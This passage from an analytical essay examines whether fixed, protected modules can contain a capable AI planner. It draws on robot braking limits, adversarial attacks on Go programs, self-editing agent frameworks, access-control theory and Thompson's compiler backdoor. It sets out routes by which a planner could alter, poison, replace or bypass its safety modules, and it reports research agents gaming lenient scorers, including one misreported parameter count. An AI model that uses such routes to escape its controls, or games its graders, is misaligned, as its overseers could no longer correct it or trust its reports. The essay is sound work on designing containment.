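| 2 m/s, 4 m/s² braking, 0.1 s delay | 0.70 m |
| The same, but speeding up at 2 m/s² during the delay | 0.82 m |
| The same as the first, but braking at only 2 m/s² on a wet floor | 1.20 m |
| The same as the first, with a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s | 1.66 m |
| 4 m/s, with the first row's braking and delay | 2.40 m |

The module must allow for the worst command, so the second row covers the case where the planner ordered the robot to speed up just before the obstacle appeared. A designer who tested the rule only at steady speeds would set the distance 12 centimetres too short. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s in the fourth row is the value used for an approaching person in ISO 13855, an international standard for placing safety sensors around machines.

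No setting protects someone who steps out from behind a shelf 0.4 metres ahead. The robot would travel half that distance before braking and would still be moving at about 1.5 m/s when it reached the person. So the module can guarantee only that the robot will stop before it hits anything that was visible at the stopping distance, as long as the brakes and floor are as good as the calculation assumes. For more protection, the designers have to lower the speed near shelves or keep people out of the area. They also have to record the assumption about the floor in a contract with the other layers, because another module might spill oil on it.

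### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a limiter of this kind since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, developed with Lockheed Martin and NASA, continually predicts the path an F-16 would take if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. A jet can't stop in mid-air, so the system's fallback has to be a manoeuvre. When the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to clear the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

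The developers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Collision prevention came last because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with low flying. The system therefore waits until a competent pilot would already have pulled up. By 2019 the Air Force had credited it with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots, and later counts put the total at about a dozen aircraft. Some of those pilots had blacked out in hard turns and could not have recovered alone.

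This is good evidence that a simple fixed rule can supervise a much more complex decision-maker for years with little loss of performance. It is weaker evidence that such a rule could contain a hostile planner. F-16 pilots want to avoid hitting the ground, and the system lets them override it, which a containment module could not allow. The system also has to let aircraft land, and it can't prevent collisions with other aircraft because they aren't on its terrain map. A planner that wanted to crash could look for situations where the rule doesn't apply, and a record of saves with cooperative pilots doesn't measure how often it would find one.

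### Surprises in well-optimised networks

The paperclip proposal, however, relies on its modules being sparse and well optimised. If that were enough to keep modules within their limits, designers would not need a separate check for modules such as robot perception, where nobody can write a simple rule for the correct answer.

The clearest evidence against this comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program that only plays Go, is far stronger than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. The attacker could query the frozen network while planning its moves to predict the replies. Training the attacker took at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

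The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. It steered games into unusual positions in which KataGo made gross mistakes. Having KataGo search far more positions reduced its losses, but the attacker still won about 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The weakness also appeared in other leading Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

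In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against the known flaw. The first was a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on hand-made examples of the troublesome positions. The second was a version trained through repeated rounds against new attackers, and the third was a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs did well against attacks they had already faced, but newly trained attackers beat the three 91%, 81% and 78% of the time respectively. Most of the attacks that worked reliably exploited variations of the original weakness.

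Freezing KataGo preserved its flaw and gave the attacker an unchanging target. A factory planner would have the same advantage over a fixed module if it could send commands, observe the results and try again. A module's average performance on a test set doesn't measure its performance on inputs the planner chooses. A perception module might miss a person in only one of every million ordinary images, but if the planner discovers what causes the error and can arrange the scene, the module may miss the person every time.

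Removing weights from a network does not reliably remove surprises, which weakens the objection the respondent could raise that KataGo is neither small nor sparse. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues removed large fractions of the weights from image classifiers. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the networks did much worse on a small set of images, mostly unusual ones. That loss would hardly affect the results of a competition for the sparsest network with the best score.

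Small size does help in another way, by making some networks possible to analyse. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined networks of 300 artificial neurons each that advise drones on avoiding other aircraft. Their program's analysis covered every input in a given range and proved several safety properties. It also found an input that violated one property, and ran out of time on another. The case for small modules is therefore that engineers can sometimes prove that they have certain properties, which a high score cannot do.

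Where proof is impossible, the designer can make the module's limit independent of the learned network. A robot could use the network to recognise parts, while a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object and triggers the brakes if it is too close. Fooling the network would then spoil the robot's work, but the brakes would still function. This won't help with limits that require recognition, such as never gripping a human hand.

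### Stateless services and complete models

Five years after proposing weak links and bottlenecks, Monroe set out a fuller design in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. It draws on the work of the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues in *The Open Agency Model* that people should give consequential tasks to "open agencies", in which AI systems plan and carry out work under human guidance, rather than to single opaque agents. Monroe's version cuts each task into short subtasks and gives each one to a fresh copy of a model, whose memory is wiped afterwards. Software engineers call components that keep nothing between requests "stateless services". The copies exchange messages in a fixed format, and their weights never change after testing.

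A detector on each model measures how similar the current input is to the training data, and the system shuts down when the input is too unfamiliar. In Monroe's view, this turns a general system into a narrow one, and the tolerance for unfamiliar input determines how narrow. Some machines can't safely stop at any moment, such as a surgical robot halfway through an operation. For these, Monroe relies on physical interlocks, tethering the robot and restricting its network links so that it can kill no one but the patient.

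Wiping a module's memory can prevent failures caused by errors that build up as it runs. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its clock had grown to about a third of a second. A restart would have cleared the error. Wiping memory also lets tests match service conditions much more closely, because the module starts from the same clean state in both.

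Monroe also expects that wiping a model's memory will make sabotage difficult. In a discussion under Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that language models learn about far more than the task at hand, because they train on so much internet text. Monroe replied that a model with no history still cannot tell whether its task is real, whether other systems are checking its work, or whether it is still in training. Elsewhere Monroe suggests giving a model thousands of large design tasks, inspecting them all for sabotage, and only then slipping in the real one. This works only if the inspectors can recognise sabotage and nothing in the real task reveals that it is real.

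A stateless module cannot enforce some limits by itself, a problem the proposal does not address. Without a record of past requests, it can cap a single order but not a daily total, so another component has to keep the count, and that component is not stateless. Earlier actions also leave traces in the world. After the robot sprays a stuck bolt, the residue remains even if the robot's memory is wiped before the next step.

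The detector faces the same problem as the Go program, because the planner selects the detector's inputs. Even without an opponent, unfamiliarity is hard to measure. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than their training photographs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detection methods they examined. A detector can reduce accidents caused by odd inputs, but its makers can't rely on it against a planner that has time to experiment.

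David Manheim, who researches AI risk and policy, made a broader objection to Monroe. The two had been discussing Mobileye, which develops driving systems. Monroe admired a design in which separate camera, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar systems each watch for collisions. The car acts if any of them detects a collision, so it misses one only if all three fail at once. By multiplying the failure rates, Monroe calculated that three systems that each miss one hazard in 1,000 would jointly miss one in a billion.

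Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the failures are independent. If thick fog hides one hazard in 100,000 from all three systems, the joint rate is at least one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the rate that multiplying gives. Monroe conceded that most failures would come from where the systems are coupled. The same caution applies to another of Monroe's examples, in which a language model breaks a rule in 10% of outputs and misses 20% of those cases when it checks its own work. The combined rate is 2% on ordinary inputs, but a caller could search for inputs that make the model both break the rule and miss the violation.

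Manheim replied that Monroe had misunderstood Mobileye's approach. Manheim was referring to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for following distances and right of way. Like the stopping example above, its formula for the distance to the car ahead allows for speeding up during the delay. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but it could still be in one. Monroe was describing how the car senses obstacles, so the two were partly talking about different parts of Mobileye's work.

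Manheim's main point was that such a guarantee needs complete models of the domain and of how things can fail. Engineers can come close on a road, because vehicles obey known physics and traffic law determines who should give way. Nobody has comparable models for everything a general AI might do. Manheim's earlier *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (2018) makes a related argument, that provable limits are possible only when a system's dynamics are fully known.

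Monroe asked in reply what a complete threat model would have to contain, and which tasks restricted models could not do. The models would take requests from authorised users and produce outputs that people can read. Monroe argued that the approach would work at any scale as long as someone could check the result, ideally in simulation. An airliner built to a specification or a whole computer chip would qualify.

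Manheim agreed that the method works if the range of actions is small enough for a program to describe what must not happen, and if the list of threats is complete. He also agreed that checkers for individual tasks are possible in principle, though they soon become unwieldy. But he argued that a system whose acceptable outputs people can define in advance is a narrow AI, so the method cannot produce a general one. Monroe offered GPT-4 as a counterexample. It handles tasks nobody listed beforehand, yet on an isolated computer it can only put text on a screen. A robot bolted to a mount is similar, since its commands can reach only the parts they are wired to.

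Monroe has the stronger argument on the narrow question of generality, because a system that reasons generally can still be restricted in what it operates. But the wires limit only where a command arrives. Its effects depend on who reads the text or what the robot is holding, so to rule out harm the designer still needs the model of the domain that Manheim asked for. Benchmarks don't replace that model. To show with 95% confidence that a module fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure, and the result covers only inputs like those in the trials.

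Monroe's interlocks withstand the objection better than the detector does, because they need a much smaller model. An engineer who tethers a surgical robot has to know how far it can reach and what it is connected to, but does not need to foresee every way its software might go wrong. The history of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, supports this. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) found that its makers had relied on software for protection that the earlier Therac-20 had provided with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks. The Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors, but when operators triggered it, the machine blew a fuse and the patient was unharmed.

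## Blocking changes from above

A module that keeps its limit under every command is little use if the planner can change the module. The 2021 respondent briefly tells designers to disable modification from higher layers. The obvious way is to deny the planner write access to the module's files, but a planner could also change the module's settings, influence what it learns, trigger its replacement, or build something else to do its work.

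### Five routes

The most direct way for a planner to change a module is to edit its code or weights. Engineers can prevent this by keeping them in read-only memory, or on a separate computer that accepts only the module's ordinary commands. File permissions are weaker, because a planner that runs programs on the same computer could get around them through a single fault in the operating system. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) adds a file check to a research agent that can propose changes to its own prompts and tools. A protected program rejects any change unless the files that the agent must not touch are still byte-for-byte identical to the originals. This catches edits made by any method, as long as nobody has altered the program that makes the comparison.

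Changing a setting can do as much damage as changing the code. The mobile robot's stopping rule was calculated for brakes that slow it at 4 m/s². If the planner raised that figure to 8, the module would run the same tested code but start braking 0.45 metres from an obstacle instead of 0.7, and the robot would hit it at about 1.4 m/s. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that rewrites its own program, and they single out the setting that selects its AI model. Switching models can make the agent more capable, alter what it refuses to do and multiply its costs, while its interface looks the same. They therefore put this choice on a separate channel for the operator. In a factory, engineers can store settings with the code and protect both in the same way. Some values, such as the weight of a load, have to change in service, so the module needs either its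 own sensor for them or a fixed range in which every value is safe.

If a module keeps learning, the planner can influence what it learns from. The planner could send robots down empty corridors for a month, and a perception module that trained on its own recordings might become worse at recognising people. Freezing the module's weights prevents this while the system runs, but does not help if engineers later retrain the module on the factory's logs, because the planner's commands shaped those logs.

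Stored memories can change a system in a similar way. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a written description of itself as careful, replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description. A second language model rated the decisiveness of the answers at 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. This figure is rough because the experiment had only five test tasks and one judge, but the result shows why restoring a file may not restore a module that stores memories. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, distinguish permission to store something from its authority to influence later actions. A module could apply this distinction by keeping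 a log for engineers that its own controller never reads.

Every factory needs a way to replace a faulty module, and the planner may be able to trigger the replacement. The standard protection is a signed update. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a code from the new software, and the module loads only software with a valid code. The code shows who approved the software, but not whether it is safe. Older versions also have valid codes, so a planner could reinstall one with a known fault unless the module also blocks earlier versions.

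Someone other than the planner also has to decide which replacements to approve. In Ouroboros, a program computes a fingerprint of each proposed change before and after review, and cancels the change if the two differ. The operator's stop command goes to a supervisor program before the agent can process it. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no attempt to resist shutdown in a deployment that had run for 161 days, but they followed only that agent closely. They acknowledge that the reviewers, which are language models, may share the agent's blind spots. Human reviewers have different weaknesses. For example, a planner may be able to influence them.

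The rule for approving changes needs at least as much protection as the modules. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, but a change that lets skills skip their security check can affect many later updates. The rule therefore belongs in the protected layer, the part of a self-modifying system that the system has no authority to edit.

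Finally, the planner could leave a module unchanged and build a substitute. An executive whose arms cannot exceed 1 m/s might have layer 0 assemble a faster arm from spare motors. Read-only storage and signatures do not prevent this. Designers can make the existing motors respond only to the module's controller, which stops the executive from connecting them to anything else, but this does not cover motors that the executive buys or makes. To rule those out, the designers need to limit what the factory can build, so they must again consider which outcomes the whole system can reach.

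### Can the planner ever gain the right?

A planner that has no right to edit a module might still be able to acquire that right. Suppose the planner can assign jobs to a maintenance program, and that program gives write access to whoever is carrying out a repair. The planner could then gain write access by assigning a repair to itself. A designer would like a program that reads all the permission rules and reports whether any sequence of steps would let the planner gain the right to edit a module.

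*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no program can determine, for every possible system, whether a given access right can leak. The paper models a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file, a device or another subject. The cells contain rights, such as "read", "write" or "own". A fixed list of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell that did not contain it before. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can leak a given right from a given starting table.

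The proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape. A right the subject holds over itself records the symbol in that cell, and an "own" right links each cell to the next. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out one of the machine's rules, and creating a subject lengthens the tape. A chosen right then leaks exactly when the machine enters a chosen state. No procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will enter a given state, so none can answer the safety question for every system of rights.

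The question is decidable for some restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues showed that a program can always decide it if each command makes only one change to the table. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is to compute. The question is also decidable if no command can create new subjects or objects, because there are then only finitely many tables. Forbidding the deletion of rights is not enough by itself. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, note that the question remains undecidable for systems that can only grow. But in the same year as the original proof, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system for which the time needed to decide the question grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational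 Results*.

The theorem means that a designer who allows arbitrary rules for passing on rights cannot count on any checker to give an answer, though it may still be possible to check a particular factory. The designer should choose simpler rules at the start. The rules for creating subjects need particular care, since a factory that builds robots may add a new subject whenever a robot comes online. If all robots of one type share a single row in the table, building another robot of that type adds nothing to the table.

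A table with the same five layers as subjects and objects, and three rights, has 75 possible entries and about 4 × 10²² possible states. A program does not need to examine every state. If no command deletes a right, it can build up the set of obtainable rights in rounds, as for the reachable outcomes, and will finish within 75 rounds. If some commands delete rights, the program can ignore the deletions. It may then report leaks that could never happen, but it will not miss a real one, because no command requires a right to be absent.

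The simplest choice is to give the running system no commands that change rights. Even then, the table covers only what the designer put in it. It can show that the executive will never gain write access to layer 0, but it has no entry for a second arm that the executive might build later.

### When a planner gains from changing itself

This protection would matter less if a planner had no reason to interfere with its modules. The commenter under sxae's question who works on autonomy systems expected an AI to gain nothing by changing the software that executes its networks.

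Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examine the question mathematically. At each step, their agents choose an action and may also choose a new policy (the rule by which they select actions) or a new utility function (the measure by which they score what happens). The result depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best move is to adopt a function that gives every possible history the highest score, after which nothing it does makes any difference to its score.
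- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current function, but its predictions leave out the effect of self-modification on its later behaviour. It therefore sees no difference between modifying itself and not doing so, and may do either at any time, even when the change is disastrous by its own measure.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current function and predicts how a change will affect what it does later. It makes only changes that do not reduce its expected score under that function.

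The realistic agent is safest for someone who wants the agent to keep its present goal, but fixed modules are meant for a planner whose goal may be terrible. A realistic paperclip maximizer would protect its goal and judge every module by its effect on the number of paperclips. The agents in the paper also have unlimited computing power, so an optimal one cannot improve on its policy by rewriting it. A real planner can run short of computing power, and its modules deliberately restrict its options, so a realistic one would have a reason to raise the arm's speed cap if that would produce more paperclips.

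### How Exo protects part of itself

*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an AI agent rewrite most of its own harness, the program around a language model that assembles its prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. The paper measures what an agent can gain from these rewrites while the model's weights stay fixed. The researchers were concerned about accidents rather than hostile planners. A bad edit could disable the agent and the code it would need to repair itself, or erase the record of what it had tried.

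They therefore divide the system in two. At step t, its state is

sₜ = (dₜ, eₜ, πₜ)

where d is the stored data, e is the isolated workspace with its files and running programs, and π is the version of the editable harness now in use. The agent chooses an operation a, and a protected mechanism K carries it out:

sₜ₊₁ = K(sₜ, aₜ)

K enforces a rule about history and a rule about replacement. Let H(d) be the record of every message, tool call, result and harness change. The history rule requires H(dₜ) to be an unchanged opening part of H(dₜ₊₁), so the agent can add entries to the record but cannot alter or delete any.

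To replace its harness, the agent edits a copy of the harness code in its workspace with its ordinary tools, then asks K to activate the new version, π′. A separate program called the guardian, G, examines the new version. If G(sₜ, π′) = 1, the new version takes over with the history intact. Otherwise, the old version keeps running. K records the request and its outcome in either case.

The paper's appendix proves that the history rule still holds after any number of edits. Suppose the rule holds at the start, every operation that affects protected data goes through K, and no single operation that K allows can break the rule. Then the rule holds after the first step and, by induction, after every later one. A similar argument covers the guardian. If the first version of the harness has some property and the guardian accepts only versions that have it, every version has that property when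 it takes over. Neither argument depends on how the agent chooses its edits, so both would hold whether the planner is careless or hostile.

Designers of fixed modules must put most of their work into making those assumptions true. An agent that could write directly to the storage would bypass K, and the researchers note that Exo's broadly writable development configuration does not enforce the restrictions. The guardian guarantees only what it checks, which by default is that the new version's code builds into a working program. A harness that would later delete every file in its workspace could pass. The researchers suggest stricter guardians, such as ones that test the new version in a copy of the environment or require a person's approval, but leave them to future work. The proof also does not ensure that the agent keeps working, and restoring an earlier version does not reverse effects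 outside the system.

The protected part is also difficult to verify because of its size. Exo's core runtime, including the protected mechanisms, has about 20,000 lines of code, while the editable harness starts with about 1,000.

The researchers measured the gains by giving two agents the same starting harness, model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and feedback, but letting only one edit the harness.

| Test | Measure | Without editing | With editing |
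|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (requests involving everyday apps) | Tasks passed | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| | Model cost per task | $0.359 | $0.141 |
| SREGym (faults in running services) | Median time to diagnose | 81 s | 53 s |
| | Model cost per incident | $0.892 | $0.584 |
| Continual Learning Bench (coding) | Issues resolved | 100% | 100% |
| | Model cost per issue | $0.507 | $0.436 |

On AppWorld, the agents practised on 50 tasks and then faced 100 variants without feedback. The average total cost, including practice, fell from $57.36 to $32.70. One edit that saved money added a tool that fetched documentation for several apps in one call. Previously, the agent had looked up the same information repeatedly.

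Editing did not always lower costs. In a version of the online game RuneScape, agents tried to complete as many quests as possible, and the steps largely differed from quest to quest. Exo spent $0.28 per quest point, compared with $0.24 and $0.21 for two harnesses without self-improvement. On AppWorld, a weaker model, GPT-5 mini, made few edits and did not reuse the tools it built, and its costs hardly changed.

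These results partly support the commenter. The gains came from changing tools and prompts, which resemble the nodes of the commenter's graph, and not from changing the software underneath. But Exo did not allow its agents to edit K, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have gained by doing so. The results count more clearly against expecting the planner to be indifferent to freezing layers 0 to 3, because those layers do the kind of work that Exo's agents made cheaper by editing. So far the measured benefit is mostly lower cost and time, with about the same number of tasks completed, though a competitive business would still care about a 61% saving.

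Exo's agents also built substitutes without any hostile purpose. In RuneScape, one agent replaced a long series of decisions with a tool that chose a combat skill, trained it for three minutes, collected nearby items and stopped if health was low. The tool used the same game interface, so it could do only what the agent could already do one step at a time. A factory planner that built such shortcuts would stay within its module limits. The limits fail only if the substitute can affect the world without going through the modules.

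### Whether fixed structure lasts

Some people who work on AI alignment argue more broadly against relying on any fixed part of a capable system. In their view, a highly capable mind must be able to gain knowledge, and gaining a lot of it deeply changes how the mind works. The mind's goals drive those changes and put pressure on every part of it, so an architecture, a constraint or a data format will last only if something actively keeps it in place. A designer who wants a limit to last has to know what would preserve it, and most structures have nothing to preserve them.

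One objection is that some systems learn constantly without changing their architecture. A program that applies Bayes' rule, for example, revises its probabilities with each observation but keeps the same rule. Defenders reply that the thinking may stop happening in the part a designer wrote. The program could come to entertain ideas that match nothing in the memory labelled "hypotheses". Critics also doubt that a very capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Others say they cannot assess the argument because it is unclear how knowledge leads to deep change, and how deep change leads to strong goals that act on everything. These criticisms are fair, since the argument gives no measurements and does not estimate how quickly a structure would disappear.

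The argument is also mainly about structures inside a mind that can reshape itself, whereas a read-only chip keeps its contents whatever the planner's goals are. But the reply about hypotheses does apply to fixed modules. The planner could leave the chip unchanged and move the work somewhere else, which is the substitute route again. Engineers therefore need to check both that the module is unchanged and that the work still goes through it. If the factory makes 500 parts on a day when layer 0 recorded the movements for only 300, something else is probably making the rest.

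### Protected but wrong

The Infinity Machine shows that a protected module can still do its job badly. Ganesan, an independent researcher, divided the system into a *kernel*, which the agent cannot change, and a *genome*, which it can change with the kernel's approval. The kernel includes the programs that score the agents' work, the hidden test data and the spending limits. The genome includes prompts, tools and stored lessons. Ganesan's rule was that the kernel must contain anything that would let an agent change its own grade.

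The agents still exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round of attempts. In one task, the score rewarded small neural networks, and the agents reported a network as having one parameter when a strict count gave five. In another, the formula for partial credit ranked an unconfirmed answer above a confirmed one. The agents didn't need to edit a scorer, because the rules in the kernel were wrong and it applied them as written.

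Ganesan repaired the scorers by hand and found that hidden test data and trials with known right and wrong answers were more effective than better instructions to the agents. In two of the four cases, the agents had disclosed the loophole in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Such reports are therefore worth reading, but they don't protect against a planner that hides what it is doing.

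An error in a later run got past all the checks. Ganesan pointed an agent to a published table of sorting networks, which put a list of numbers in order using as few comparisons as possible. The agent had to choose an entry to improve on and write the program for scoring solutions, with no further human involvement. The best known network for the chosen size used 180 comparisons. The agent entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored about 0.45, and a new record of 179 would have scored about 0.36. The kernel tested the scorer on known cases, a second agent tried to trick it, and a third checked the final answer independently, but none of them noticed that better answers got lower scores. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have discarded it and reported a worse network.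 Ganesan had made the same mistake when setting up another task.

These cases are evidence against treating protection as a sign of quality, although they come from one person's project with no repeated trials. The project provides very little evidence about whether the protection would last. The kernel formally tested only one change that the system proposed making to itself. The change raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944, but the kernel rejected it because it doubled the cost and the permitted increase was 50%. All the system's discoveries came from its original genome. Ganesan saw no attempt to read the hidden data or escape the isolated workspace, but did not search the records systematically for one.

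The repairs also show a conflict in the proposal for fixed modules. Ganesan could correct the scorers because a person outside the system had the authority to change them. If nobody can change a module, its faults are permanent, but any way to repair it can also be used to replace it. Hard-wiring resolves this by allowing repairs only while the system is off, so operators may have to choose between stopping the factory and running it with a known fault.

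### Flaws older than the freeze

A module can also contain a fault that engineers will not find by reading its code. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide such a flaw in a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. The question from sxae applied this flaw to AI.

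Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen the alteration. But programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the existing version to build the next one. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which recognised when the compiler was compiling its own source code and inserted both alterations into the result. After building this version, he could restore the original source code. Every new compiler built from the clean source with the altered compiler would still contain both alterations.

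Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who rely on tools they cannot trust. The same trick could work in other programs that handle programs and in a processor's microcode, and it gets harder to detect at lower levels. The blog post *Ken Thompson* (wiert.me, 2016) lists later cases in which malicious software spread through the programming tools Delphi, in 2009, and Apple's Xcode, in 2015.

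Freezing a module makes matters worse if its machine code contains such a flaw, because read-only storage prevents engineers from repairing the flaw and the manufacturer's signature certifies the flawed code. A byte-for-byte comparison with the original finds no difference because the original has the flaw too. Engineers therefore have to look for inherited flaws before they freeze a module.

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling is a good way to test a compiler for hidden flaws. Engineers build the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an independent source, then use the result to build the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden flaw and the build process always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the suspect compiler exactly. A difference calls for investigation. The method fails if both compilers contain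 the same flaw, but an attacker would have had to corrupt both. So sxae was too pessimistic in suggesting that nobody could ever find such a flaw.

The test does not carry over easily to neural networks. Two training programs given the same examples will normally produce different weights, even if neither program has been tampered with, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. If engineers have recorded every detail of the original training, they can repeat it exactly and confirm that the weights came from the stated data. But the repeated training will also reproduce the effects of any flaw in that data.

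Inherited flaws matter more now that AI systems write much of the code at some laboratories. AI tools helped build both protected layers described above. Krentsel and colleagues did all their coding with Claude Code or Codex, and Ganesan wrote the Infinity Machine's harness with assistance from Claude. Neither paper reports a deliberate flaw, and ordinary mistakes are a more likely problem. But if an earlier version of the planner helps write the modules, denying the current version access to them does not remove any flaws the earlier version introduced.

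Small modules are again an advantage. People can write a short speed limiter themselves, or have an AI system write it and use a separate program to check a proof that the code enforces the limit. Checking the machine code instead of the source code removes the need to trust the compiler. The engineers still have to trust the proof checker and the processor, and Thompson's warning about microcode applies to the processor.

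## Checking whether module limits survive composition

A module keeps its limit when engineers join it to other modules, as long as the assumptions behind the limit still hold. A limit on the whole system follows from the module limits only if those limits together rule out every way of breaking the system limit.

To see why, let Lᵢ be the set of states in which module i is within its limit. Suppose engineers have shown that module i stays in Lᵢ whatever commands it receives and whatever happens around it. Joining the module to a factory only settles which commands arrive and what happens around it, so the factory never leaves Lᵢ either. The same goes for every other module, so the reachable outcomes R satisfy

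R ⊆ L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

If no forbidden state lies in all of these sets at once, then R ∩ F = ∅ and the factory stays within its bound, whatever planner runs it. Otherwise, the module limits alone are not enough to tell whether the bound holds, and engineers have to work out whether the planner can reach any forbidden state that lies in all of the sets.

Suppose one module drives an arm at up to 1 m/s, measured from the arm's base, and another drives the vehicle carrying the arm at up to 2 m/s. If the arm swings forward while the vehicle moves, it can travel at 3 m/s relative to the floor without breaking either limit. The two module limits are therefore enough to enforce an overall limit of 3 m/s but not one of 2 m/s, even when both modules work as intended. To enforce the 2 m/s limit, the designers would have to lower one of the module limits or stop the arm from swinging while the vehicle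 moves.

Speeds add together, so this check is a single sum. It is harder to check for outcomes that need several different things at once, such as a tool, a material and a place to use them.

### Capabilities that appear only in combination

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents such outcomes with a capability hypergraph, which consists of a finite set V of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule (S, T), the capabilities in T become available once all the prerequisites in S are present. A rule is like an arrow in an ordinary graph, except that it can start from several points together.

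The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything obtainable from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears:

C₀ = A

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ together with T, for every rule (S, T) whose prerequisites all lie in Cₖ

The procedure is the same as for reachable outcomes, but applied to capabilities instead of states. F is now the set of forbidden capabilities, and A is safe when cl(A) contains none of them.

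Spera's main theorem is that joining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. The proof is an example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f, and a single rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each their own closure, so both are safe. The closure of {u₁, u₂} is {u₁, u₂, f}, so their union is unsafe. The two pieces of uranium that are harmless apart fit this pattern.

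The rule in the example is a conjunctive dependency, meaning that it adds a new capability only when two or more others are present together. Joining two safe sets can't produce an unsafe one without such a rule. If every rule has a single prerequisite, each capability in the closure traces back through a chain of rules to one starting capability. That capability belongs to one of the two sets, so the chain was already available before they were joined. A designer can therefore concentrate on rules that combine capabilities from different modules.

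Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long known that facts can together imply something that none of them implies alone, and security researchers have studied attackers who gain access by combining minor privileges. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the closure calculation is the same as evaluating a program in the simplest form of Datalog, a rule language that database researchers have studied for decades.

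### The leased hall

The paperclip factory gives an example in which both modules obey sensible limits. Layer 3, the investment module, may lease halls, with a cap on the rent. Layer 2, the layout module, may place robots in any hall the firm holds, and nowhere else. The designers want robots to work only in hall A, where the factory starts, and hall B next door. The rules are:

| Rule | Prerequisites | Result |
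|---|---|---|
| 1 | authority to lease | hall B, some other hall |
| 2 | authority to place robots, hall A | robots in hall A |
| 3 | authority to place robots, hall B | robots in hall B |
| 4 | authority to place robots, some other hall | robots in some other hall (forbidden) |

Layers 2 and 3 both pass when an engineer checks each one separately. The check of layer 3 starts with hall A and the authority to lease, and the closure adds hall B and another hall, but no robots. The check of layer 2 starts with hall A and the authority to place robots, and the closure adds only robots in hall A.

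The joint check starts with all three capabilities. Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter of its missing prerequisites. It takes the available capabilities from a queue one at a time and lowers the counter of every rule that needs that capability. When a rule's counter reaches zero, the algorithm applies the rule and adds whatever the rule produces to the queue.

The repair is to give layer 2 a fixed list containing halls A and B, which deletes rule 4. The two runs go as follows:

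| Capability taken | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| authority to lease | rule 1 adds hall B and some other hall | the same |
| authority to place robots | rules 2, 3 and 4 each need one more | rules 2 and 3 each need one more |
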